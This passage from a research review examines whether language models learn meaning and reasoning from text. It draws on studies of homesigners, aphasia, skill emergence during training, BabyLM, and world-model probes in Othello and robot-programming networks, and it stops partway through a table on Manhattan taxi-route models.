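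GPT-4 does better than many blind people on plain facts about colour. It answers that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink, while in earlier research only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white. This may be because a model is trained on far more language than a person ever hears. Someone who has heard few statements about axolotls has to infer their colour, while a model may be able to memorise it. Gaps in blind people's knowledge of colour therefore do not mark the limit of what can be learned from text, and a model's correct answers do not show that it makes the inferences blind people make.

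### Growing up without a language

Deaf people who never meet a signer usually invent gestures, called homesign, to communicate with their families. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four homesigners in Nicaragua. All four were adults aged 26 to 35, although Lupyan and colleagues cite the study as evidence about deaf children. The homesigners had spent their lives watching other people and got on well with family and neighbours. Their gestures had some grammatical structure, but nobody around them fully shared the system.

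Gagne and Coppola tested whether homesigners understand that people can hold false beliefs and act on them. Psychologists usually test this by telling a story, which would be unfair to someone without a language, so each participant experienced the mistake first. The participant picked a plate of four cookies over plates of one and two, then found that the four were ceramic fakes. The experimenter put everything back and brought in a newcomer, and the participant earned money for predicting which plate the newcomer would pick. The correct answer is the plate of four, because the newcomer does not know about the fakes. In another task, the participant found a key inside a matchbox, then predicted whether a newcomer would match the box with something to light or with a lock.

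Two other groups of Nicaraguan adults took the same tests: hearing Spanish speakers with hardly any schooling, and the first signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which emerged around 1980 when deaf children came together at a newly expanded school in Managua.

| Group | People | Average years of school | Passed with cookies | Passed with matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
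| First signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 6 | 10.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 8 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |

The homesigners did well on related tasks that did not involve beliefs. For example, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck and replaced the duck with a truck before the picture was visible. All four homesigners knew that the photograph would show the duck. They could therefore keep track of an outdated picture, but none of them predicted a choice based on a false belief.

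However, the study tested only four homesigners, and half of the Spanish speakers also failed the cookie task. If each homesigner had the same 50% chance of passing, all four would fail about 6% of the time. The same calculation for the matchbox task gives about 15%. Lack of schooling doesn't obviously explain the homesigners' results, since the Spanish speakers had no more schooling than they did.

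Gagne and Coppola also describe an earlier study that compared two generations of Nicaraguan signers. The first had only one another to learn from, while the second learned the language from the first. As adults, the first generation passed false belief tasks less often and used fewer verbs for mental states when describing people's actions in videos. Both generations were deaf and had attended the same school, so the second generation's richer language is a plausible reason for the difference.

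Lupyan and colleagues cite similar findings about other abilities. Gentner and colleagues found in 2013 that deaf children without a conventional sign language struggled with spatial reasoning. In 2011, Spaepen and colleagues found that adults without number words had difficulty representing exact quantities even though they lived in a society that used numbers, which suggests that watching other people count and pay was not enough to learn this skill.

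These findings give reason to doubt that video would supply most of what text leaves out. The homesigners had normal sight and had watched people for decades, yet they did not make a prediction that some of their neighbours made. But they lacked more than vocabulary and grammar. They also lacked the conversations in which people who share a language explain what they were thinking, correct misunderstandings and tell stories about mistakes. A text-only model cannot take part in such conversations during pretraining, but its training text contains many of them.

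### Losing a language

Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 patients who had aphasia after a stroke in the left half of the brain with 23 who had a stroke there but no aphasia. All of them took two picture tests that required no speech. In Picture Arrangement, the patient arranges scrambled pictures into a story. In Picture Completion, which takes less reasoning, the patient points to what is missing from a drawing.

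Stroke patients with aphasia scored 35% on Picture Arrangement, compared with 61% for those without aphasia, and 49% on Picture Completion, compared with 69%. After adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of brain damage, Baldo and colleagues found a statistically significant gap only on Picture Arrangement. They concluded that language supports reasoning.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The raw gaps of 26 and 20 points are not very different, and a gap that reaches statistical significance can be only slightly larger than one that doesn't. Seven of the patients with aphasia scored in the significantly impaired range on Picture Completion and only five did on Picture Arrangement, which is the opposite of what the conclusion would suggest. The patients with aphasia also had more than four times as much brain damage on average, and a statistical adjustment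 may not fully correct for that.

Other studies support Baldo's conclusion. *Inner Speech* describes a study in which 107 patients with left-sided strokes took Raven's matrices, a test in which a person chooses the piece that completes a pattern. Patients with aphasia did worse than the others, particularly on puzzles that required reasoning about relations rather than matching shapes by eye. Baldo and colleagues also tested a deaf woman known as Chelsea, who first encountered language at 32, when she received hearing aids, and never learned much of it. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but much worse on Raven's matrices and Picture Arrangement. Chelsea had no brain damage that could explain her results, but she is only one person.

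The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from individuals. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes people with global aphasia, who can neither produce nor understand more than a few words. Some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about causes and handle complicated social situations. Xie and Alanwar add algebra and reasoning about other people's minds. If one person with almost no language can do algebra, an adult does not need a working command of language to do it. A low average across many patients is weaker evidence, because a stroke that damages language often damages other abilities too. Language could still make some reasoning easier.

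Brain scans of healthy people support the same separation. The language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, becomes active when people listen to, read or produce sentences. It does not respond when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson used evidence of this kind to argue in 2024 that language is for communication and that thought does not depend on it.

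Piantadosi also co-wrote *Meaning without reference in large language models*, which argues that models can learn meaning from text. The two positions are compatible, because even if thought does not take place in language, a learner might still acquire much of it by reading.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues use the brain evidence to distinguish two kinds of language skill. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", even though "bedroom" is closer to the verb, and that "a days" is wrong while "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

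Mahowald and colleagues think people confuse fluency with thought because, among humans, anyone who writes fluently can also think. A machine can be fluent without thinking. When GPT-2 was asked to continue a sentence about the meaning of life, for example, it wrote, "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but makes little sense. In April 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that the best models had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was still patchy. More training text had improved formal competence drastically and functional competence less consistently, so developers had turned to reinforcement learning from people's ratings and to connecting models with outside tools.

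Mahowald and colleagues conclude that predicting the next word is enough for formal competence but not necessarily for functional competence. The brain evidence alone cannot establish this, because it concerns which parts of an adult's brain do which work, and a network with a different structure might learn both skills from the same text. They accept that people convey much of their knowledge and common sense through language, so a model can learn some of it from text. Their case for a gap between the two kinds of competence therefore depends on how models perform, and the models they assessed are now old.

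Lupyan and colleagues object to inferring that abilities are independent because they use separate brain areas. They argue that as people become expert at a language, the brain may come to handle grammar and the sounds of speech in specialised areas. This would not show that the rest of thought developed without help from language. What people learn through language may remain after they lose language, just as someone who learned geography from an atlas still knows it after losing the atlas.

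The evidence on understanding other people's minds fits the view that language helps people acquire this ability but is not needed to use it afterwards. Adults who lose their language through a stroke have no pronounced difficulty understanding what others think, while the homesigners, who never had a shared language, failed both false belief tasks. The same may be true of arithmetic, since patients who can still calculate learned number words long before their strokes. A person who had never had a language but could do algebra would be strong evidence against Lupyan and colleagues, but neither they nor Mahowald and colleagues describe such a person.

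Some experiments also suggest that language helps while people are thinking. In studies that Lupyan and colleagues cite, people learned categories more easily when the categories had names, and had more trouble learning rules when something interfered with their use of language. Xie and Alanwar give an example from perception. Russian has separate words for two shades of blue, and Russian speakers tell these shades apart faster, but they lose this advantage when doing a verbal task at the same time. These experiments avoid the problem of studying people with brain damage, but the effects are much smaller than the loss of an ability.

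Lupyan and colleagues make the same point about language models. Researchers have found specialised circuits in these models for tasks such as matching a verb to its noun, and a model probably uses quite different circuits to diagnose a patient. They say it would be a mistake to conclude that the model's skill at diagnosis is independent of language, because in a text-only model both sets of circuits would have developed from the same training text.

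## Observations of models during training

Checkpoints let researchers watch a model's abilities develop during training, but only if its developer releases them. Most models with released checkpoints are small by 2026 standards.

### The order in which skills appear

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of this kind, using 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a string of letters, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and working out who "she" refers to in a sentence. A composite task chains simple ones together. For example, to turn "child" into "CHILDREN", a model has to form the plural and put it in capitals. To turn "hola" into "olleh", it has to translate the word and then reverse it.

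Liu and colleagues tested models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from its first trillion tokens of training, or from all 300 billion for the older Pythia models. In the main analysis, they counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right.

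Copying came first. Simple operations on letters followed, along with picking facts out of a passage and working out what pronouns refer to. Next came logic and simple knowledge of the world, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last. To measure how far two models agreed on the order, Liu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. With n skills and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

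where d is the difference between a skill's positions in the two orders. Suppose two models learn the same five skills, but the second model swaps the second and third. Two of the differences are then 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If it also swaps the fourth and fifth, ρ falls to 0.8.

The correlation averaged 0.81 across pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The average covers 45 pairs, drawn from the nine models the paper lists and a tenth, Pythia-2.8B, that appears in its table of correlations. Models with quite different training data also agreed. Amber's data is mainly natural language and Crystal's leans towards code, yet their orders correlate at 0.87.

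However, the result depends on what counts as learning a skill. An appendix compares four definitions, using the nine listed models:

| A model has learned a skill when its accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| half of that model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
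| 80% of that model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed thresholds, for the good reason that a model that never gets more than 10% of translations right reaches half of its best accuracy at 5%, which may happen early and means very little. The drawback of fixed thresholds is that all the skills a model never learns tie for last place. Most tasks that involved reversing a word, for example, stayed at zero throughout training. Shared failures raise the correlation between two models, but show only that both find the same things hard.

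In 54 of 76 cases, the composite skill emerged no earlier than either of its parts. This count includes ties, which are likely with so few checkpoints. In 19 cases the composite came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. All three involved naming a first letter. The separate test of that skill used phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites used single words, so the separate test may have been harder. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose how to divide the tasks into parts, and a model may do a task some other way.

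For each task, Liu and colleagues also averaged the network's internal activity at the point where it was about to give a correct answer. Tasks with similar activity tended to have similar learning curves. They used the curves of similar tasks to predict the curve of a composite task they had left out, and on average these predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, perhaps the skill of chaining steps together.

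These results are hard to reconcile with a model that stores each answer separately, since such a model would not need to learn the parts of a task before the whole. But differences in how often things appear in the training text could explain some of the order. People write capital letters far more often than three-step sums, and a model may learn the most frequent patterns first.

### Broad categories and particular words

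Researchers disagree about whether children learn grammar from general rules or from particular examples. Some point to errors like "you can't happy me", which suggest that a child is applying a general pattern too widely. Others point out that young children often use a verb only in combinations they have already heard. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) used 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small to examine which account fits the model better.

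In one test, Jian and Manning compared verbs of giving with verbs of motion. Both can come before "to the", but "gave it to the" usually leads to a recipient, such as "public", and "went to the" leads to a place, such as "airport". For each pair of verbs, they measured how much the model's predictions for the next word differed. The predictions for the two classes diverged about 50 training steps before those for verbs within either class. If the model learned each verb separately, verbs within a class, such as "give" and "sell", should have diverged first, as they did in a simple program that only counted which words occurred with each verb. For another pair of classes, which included "meet" and "spray", the two changes happened together in the model.

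The model learned different kinds of grammar in the same order in all three training runs. Before step 100 it began to distinguish verbs that need an object from verbs that do not. The verb classes came next. Relative clauses, such as "the person that they sold the land to", came at about step 950 for some verbs and step 1,900 for others. All of these changes began within the first 0.5% of the 400,000 training steps. Jian and Manning say the sequence fits theories in which children need simpler structures before they can learn complex ones, but that differences in frequency could also produce it.

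*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports a similar progression with an invented language. Its sentences contain four types of word in a fixed order. Each type after the first divides into subtypes, and a word from one subtype can appear only with words from the matching subtype. The model had learned the broad types by step 24,000, the larger subtypes by step 69,000 and the smallest by step 134,000. Frequency may also explain this progression, because every sentence follows the broad pattern but only a quarter follow any one of the narrowest patterns.

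A model starts with rules that are too general and then narrows them. Wang and colleagues contrast this with studies in which children build up from particular cases. A child might first learn that the person named before "kick" does the kicking, and only later extend this to other verbs. If the studies are right about children, a model can end up with grammar similar to a child's after learning it in the opposite direction.

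In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how models learn to match verbs to their subjects. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from chance after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion. They broke down the internal activity of several checkpoints into a shared set of features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text, and estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb.

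After a billion tokens, the features that mattered included one for the fragment "-ans", as in "vans", and another for the word "woman". By 4 billion, one responded to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". By 286 billion, one responded to nouns made from verbs, such as "performance". Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so test scores alone would not have revealed this reorganisation. In BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, features for single languages gradually gave way to shared ones, including one for the idea of a boss. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

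The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this shift from particular tokens to general categories seems to contradict Jian and Manning. Narrow detectors can together produce predictions that treat a whole class of words alike. Bayazit and colleagues also labelled the features by hand and found the early ones harder to interpret, so they may have missed some early general features.

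### Facts before beliefs

The homesigners in Nicaragua could not predict what a person with a false belief would do. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) looked for when during training language models learn to do this. In one of their 192 short passages, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model should give "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In other versions David sees the move, so the answer is "fridge".

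Models needed both size and training data to improve. The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size. The OLMo 2 models had at least ten times as much training text, but the smallest still did not improve. Only the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters did, and only late in the first stage of pretraining.

Even these two models did well on false beliefs only when the last sentence contained "thinks". When it said only that David went to get the wine, they did worse than chance. The word "thinks" seems to have made the larger model favour the old location. Late in training, its accuracy suddenly fell on passages where David had watched the move and the last sentence said what he "thinks". It even tended to choose the old location when asked where Marta thought the wine was, though she had moved it herself. Further training after pretraining greatly improved the larger model's performance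 on false beliefs when "thinks" was absent.

Rivière and colleagues also asked about the facts of each story. The larger model learned to identify where the wine was at the beginning and end before it improved on beliefs, which fits the general pattern of models learning parts before wholes. But it never reliably learned who had put the wine in its first location. Solving the false belief problem by following the story requires that knowledge, so the model was probably relying partly on cues in the wording.

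This weakly supports the idea that language alone can teach someone to understand other minds. Unlike the homesigners, the models became sensitive to what a character knows, but only after reading far more than any person could. Most children pass tests of this by about age five.

### Training on logic first

The studies described so far observe training runs without changing them. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) changed what a model learned first. They generated formal proofs from 247 rules of logic, such as the rule that "P implies Q" and "P" together give "Q". They trained a small network with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of these proofs to predict the next step. They then discarded the parts of the network specific to logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text.

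The test used 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks. The network trained first on logic reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than one that started from random weights. At the end of training, it scored 87.4%, and the network that started from random weights scored 77.3%. Training first on nested brackets and similar patterns gave 80.3%, and training first on procedures such as sorting gave 76.8%, so training on symbols first did not always help.

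The comparison slightly favours the new method because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the networks with symbolic training reached 80%. Any task that only the ordinary network mastered would have been excluded. A gap of ten points is still large, yet the final average losses differed by only about 0.01, at 2.405 for the network that started with logic and 2.414 for the other.

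The experiment shows that a network's starting point affects how much it gains from the same text. The claim that models can begin with little still stands, since the ordinary network also learned most of the tasks. The proofs contain no English and no facts about the world, yet they helped with tasks such as forming plurals and understanding passages. Something more abstract must have transferred, such as keeping track of which symbol stands for what.

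### Children's words and models' tokens

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, which is lower than Ng's 10 million. On that estimate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is 20,000 times 100 million. One word can produce several tokens, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out, but even at two tokens per word the ratio would be 10,000.

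BabyLM is a yearly contest, first held in 2023, to train the best model on no more than 100 million words. For the first contest, the organisers supplied a collection in which more than half of the words came from speech, such as conversations and film subtitles, and about 40% came from material made for or suitable for children. The best entries beat Llama 2 on the contest's tests.

The result is less surprising given that the tests concentrated on grammar and sentence understanding. A model could do well on them without Llama 2's broad knowledge. The winning design also learned by filling in missing words, which lets a network use the text on both sides of a gap. Still, the result shows that a network can learn much of English grammar without trillions of words. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) also reports that models from the 2024 contest had learned various grammatical constructions,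 including some that look the same on the surface.

Attempts to make training more like childhood have mostly not helped. Many entrants in the first contest gave the model easy material before hard material, which Warstadt and colleagues found largely unsuccessful. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on speech addressed to children with models trained on Wikipedia, in English, French and German. In most cases, the models trained on Wikipedia learned grammar better. So the gap in efficiency probably does not come from the simple way adults talk to children.

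*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models that learn from images as well as text remained difficult to train, perhaps because of how the organisers had set up that part of the contest. Models that received corrections from a larger "teacher" model generally scored lower than models that learned only from text. Children do benefit from seeing and from conversation, so these results may be due more to crude methods than to the nature of learning. They at least show that adding images or feedback does not automatically make up for what text lacks.

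In the 2024 contest, models did better when they trained on the same words more times. The organisers judged dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, so in 2025 they limited training to a billion words in total, or ten passes through the full collection. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the latest contest includes languages other than English, which should show whether any of these findings depend on the language.

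Charpentier and colleagues concluded that models trained on a child-sized amount of text do not develop robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone. They had looked into using a prompt with no worked examples to replace the extra training that some of the contest's tests require for each model. They cite evidence that the mechanism behind in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This limitation matters more for the question of generality than what the models did learn. A five-year-old has heard only 10 to 35 million words but can learn a new game from a short explanation, and some definitions of intelligence treat this kind of efficiency as essential.

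Models learn skills in an order that partly resembles children's. Both copy before they calculate, and Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models' mathematical skills emerged in an order related to the school curriculum. But models can name the capitals of obscure countries before they can do a two-step sum, while a child usually learns simple sums first. Children can count objects and have little reason to learn those capitals, whereas a model learns whatever helps it predict its text.

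### Learning or evolution

A model needs so much text that comparing it with a child may be a mistake. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose that training is more like evolution than like one individual's learning. In their account, random starting weights and small adjustments provide the variation, the training text is a fixed environment, and prediction errors are the pressure that eliminates bad variants. They describe the network's design as a "digital genome" that limits what can develop.

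They use this to argue against the claim that language models refute Noam Chomsky's theory of an innate capacity for grammar. Dutch speakers can shorten "dat is goed" ("that is good") to "das goed", but cannot do the same in "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"). Children learn the difference without instruction. If a model learns it too, defenders of innate grammar can reply that the model went through something comparable to the evolution of a species, so its success is not evidence about what a child has to be born with.

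To support the comparison, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say that a person would need 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text. They got this number from ChatGPT, but it is about right. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read 375 billion words in that time, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. For grammar alone, though, the BabyLM results weaken the argument from scale, because the same reader would finish 100 million words in about nine months and could read them ten times in less than eight years.

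The analogy also misdescribes how training works. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, and selection acts on a population of competitors. Gradient descent adjusts a single network in a direction calculated to reduce the loss. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro treat all possible settings of the weights as the population, but almost none of those settings ever exist, so they do not compete. In this respect training is more like a teacher correcting a pupil.

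A better reason for the comparison is that pretraining gives a model the abilities it has before anyone uses it, as evolution does for a newborn animal. On this view, the affirmative argument wrongly credits the model with the search through possible weights. The training process carried out that search and produced the model, just as evolution produced the spider, which did not itself discover how to build a web. Evolution has also produced far more spiders than people, so being the product of a long search is not evidence of general intelligence.

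That would be a serious objection if trained models were like spiders in other ways. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's category of a "Darwinian creature", an organism that cannot change its behaviour through experience. Trained models fit this description poorly. In many of Liu and colleagues' tests, the model had to work out the task from examples in the prompt, and it did so without any change to its weights. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro suggest a stronger test. If pretraining has given models something like an innate grammar, they should learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little data but struggle with an invented one that breaks the rules common to human languages.

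If models pass tests of this kind, pretraining has given them an ability to learn as well as knowledge. A defender of the affirmative argument could then accept the comparison between pretraining and evolution, and argue that models are generally intelligent because of what they can learn after pretraining. People similarly attribute intelligence to a child rather than to the evolution that produced the child's abilities.

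## Experiments with models trained on small artificial worlds

It is hard to check what a network has inferred from ordinary text, because nobody has a complete record of the situations the text describes. Artificial worlds make this easier. Researchers write a program that simulates something simple, such as a board game, and turn each run into a sequence of tokens. They train a network from random weights to predict the next token, as in pretraining. The network receives only the tokens, but the researchers know the exact state of the world behind each one and can compare it with what a probe decodes from the network's activations. They also control the training data, so they can test the network on situations it cannot have memorised.

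Such a network is in much the same position as Bender and Koller's octopus, because nothing in its training indicates that the tokens stand for anything.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers often use the term "world model" loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria that an experiment can test. The basic condition is an equation:

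φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

Here w is the state of the world, and α turns it into the data the network receives. The function f is the network's computation up to some layer, and g is a probe that reads a description of the world from the activity at that layer. On the left, φ gives the same description directly from the world. For a board game, α(w) is the list of moves so far and φ(w) is the position of the pieces. Both φ and g must be simple, because a sufficiently complicated probe could compute the position on its own. Real networks need to satisfy the equation only approximately.

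Some networks would satisfy it trivially, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the description from the input. It is "emergent" only if no simple function could read the description from the output, since otherwise the task would require the network to represent it. It is "causal" if changing it changes the network's output in the way the description predicts.

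A proposed example of a causal world model is a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed that neuron at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1. The neuron is a very incomplete model of the reviewer, because the reviewer's mood alone does not determine the next character.

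These criteria concern what happens inside a network. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't want to say that it has a model of the game. The criteria don't require the network to simulate the results of actions, so a network could meet them and still lack what LeCun wants from a world model.

### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

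Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose Black opens at C5 and White replies at C6. Black's move turns the disc at D5 from white to black and White's move turns it back, but the list of moves, "C5, C6", does not mention D5.

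In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million lists of moves from Othello games in which every move was random but legal. The network had eight layers and, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), 25 million parameters. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square where a player can move, but the network was given no information that there was a board or that C5 was next to C6. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on about 140,000 championship games.

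In games that the networks had not seen, the network trained on random games chose an illegal next move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed every game that opened at C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data and retrained the network. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

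Next they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the network's activity, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can do more computation of its own. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
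| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe could read the board almost perfectly from the network trained on random games, but not from the untrained network. That alone does not show that the network uses the board to choose moves. So Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the network's activity until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, and then had the network predict the next move. If the edited position had ten legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The network could not have learned what to do in those positions by remembering similar games.

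*Agentic Large Language Models* points out a remaining worry that the nonlinear probe may itself have computed the board from a record of the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered it by training a linear probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. This probe was 99.6% accurate, while a linear probe for black, white and empty reached only 75%.

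Identifying a black disc from this code requires knowing whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black. The disc is black if both are true or both are false, which a weighted sum cannot compute. The network does not need to compute it, because the rules are the same for both players.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity. These edits left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. When they erased a disc by adding the direction for "empty", the average was 0.02.

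In Othello, the move list already shows which squares have discs on them, so representing the empty squares would not count as a learned world model. The discs' colours are harder to work out because they depend on the flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of the board a predictor can recover from the moves if it ignores every flip. Anything a probe recovers beyond that baseline reflects the effect of the flips. The paper finds that the case for a world model is strongest when discs are coded as "mine" and "yours".

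The network's internal representation of the board explains only part of what it does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network sometimes identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it represented the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a simple shortcut may be enough. Yet editing this representation still changed the network's moves in late positions, which suggests that it combines a world model with shortcuts.

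*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a "myopic" Othello network, trained to make its activity at each move useful for predicting the next move but not later ones. This network represented the board much less well than an ordinarily trained one. It also predicted moves less accurately, so the weaker board representation may be a symptom of poorer training. But the result fits the idea that the board representation forms because predicting a whole sequence encourages a network to compute information useful for later moves.

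Other researchers have found the same kind of representation in different networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports earlier work that found linear board representations even in a single-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven models learned the layout of the board and that their features were very similar.

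### A model trained on robot-control programs

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) studied programs that steer a simulated robot around an eight-by-eight grid. The robot has five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grids the program turned them into. It never showed where the robot was partway through a program.

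The model had 350 million parameters. After training, when it was given five new pairs of grids, 92.4% of the time it wrote a program that produced the right result for all five. For the first half of training, its success rate stayed at about 10%, and its programs were often highly repetitive. Over the next quarter, its programs became more varied, but only 25% were correct. Most of the improvement came in the final quarter.

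Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's activity after each command. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy closely tracked the share of correct programs as both rose. However, the activity might have contained only a list of the commands so far, and the probes might have learned to work out where those commands would take the robot.

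To test this, they kept the model's activity unchanged and altered what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, every command had the wrong meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. They calculated where the robot would be under these meanings and trained new probes to predict that from the activity. If the activity encoded only a list of commands, the altered meanings should be about as easy to learn as the true ones.

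| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The true meanings were easier for the probes to extract in every case, so the model's activity contains some information about what the commands do. The small gap for swapping left and right is unsurprising, because the robot's new path mirrors the old one unless an obstacle gets in the way. But the most powerful probe reached 76.1% even when every command had the wrong meaning. Much of its success with the true meanings could therefore come from the probe's own computation, so the weaker probes give better evidence about the model.

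Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model represents what the robot will do before it writes the commands, but the evidence is weak. Two commands ahead, the best probe was 77.3% accurate, while assuming that nothing would change was 75.6% accurate. One command ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption. Jin and Rinard also did not edit the model's activity to see whether its programs changed, so the experiment does not show that the representation affects what the model writes.

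Jin and Rinard's result still counts against Bender and Koller's claim that a model can learn from tests in a program's text only if its developer has equipped it to recognise them. Jin and Rinard's model learned from examples of input and output that appeared as ordinary tokens, with nothing added to help it recognise them.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that choosing legal moves is poor evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

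Three networks trained on routes between the places where real Manhattan taxi rides began and ended. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions, such as "N, NW, E". The street map had 4,580 intersections. The first network trained on the shortest routes, the second on routes that were shortest under varying traffic conditions, and the third on random walks through the streets.

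All three produced a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether each network treated an intersection the same way regardless of the route taken to it. They took two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination, sampled 30 continuations after one of them, and checked whether the network also accepted these after the other. The pair failed if the network rejected any continuation. They also created detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with another legal one.

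| | Shortest routes | Varying traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
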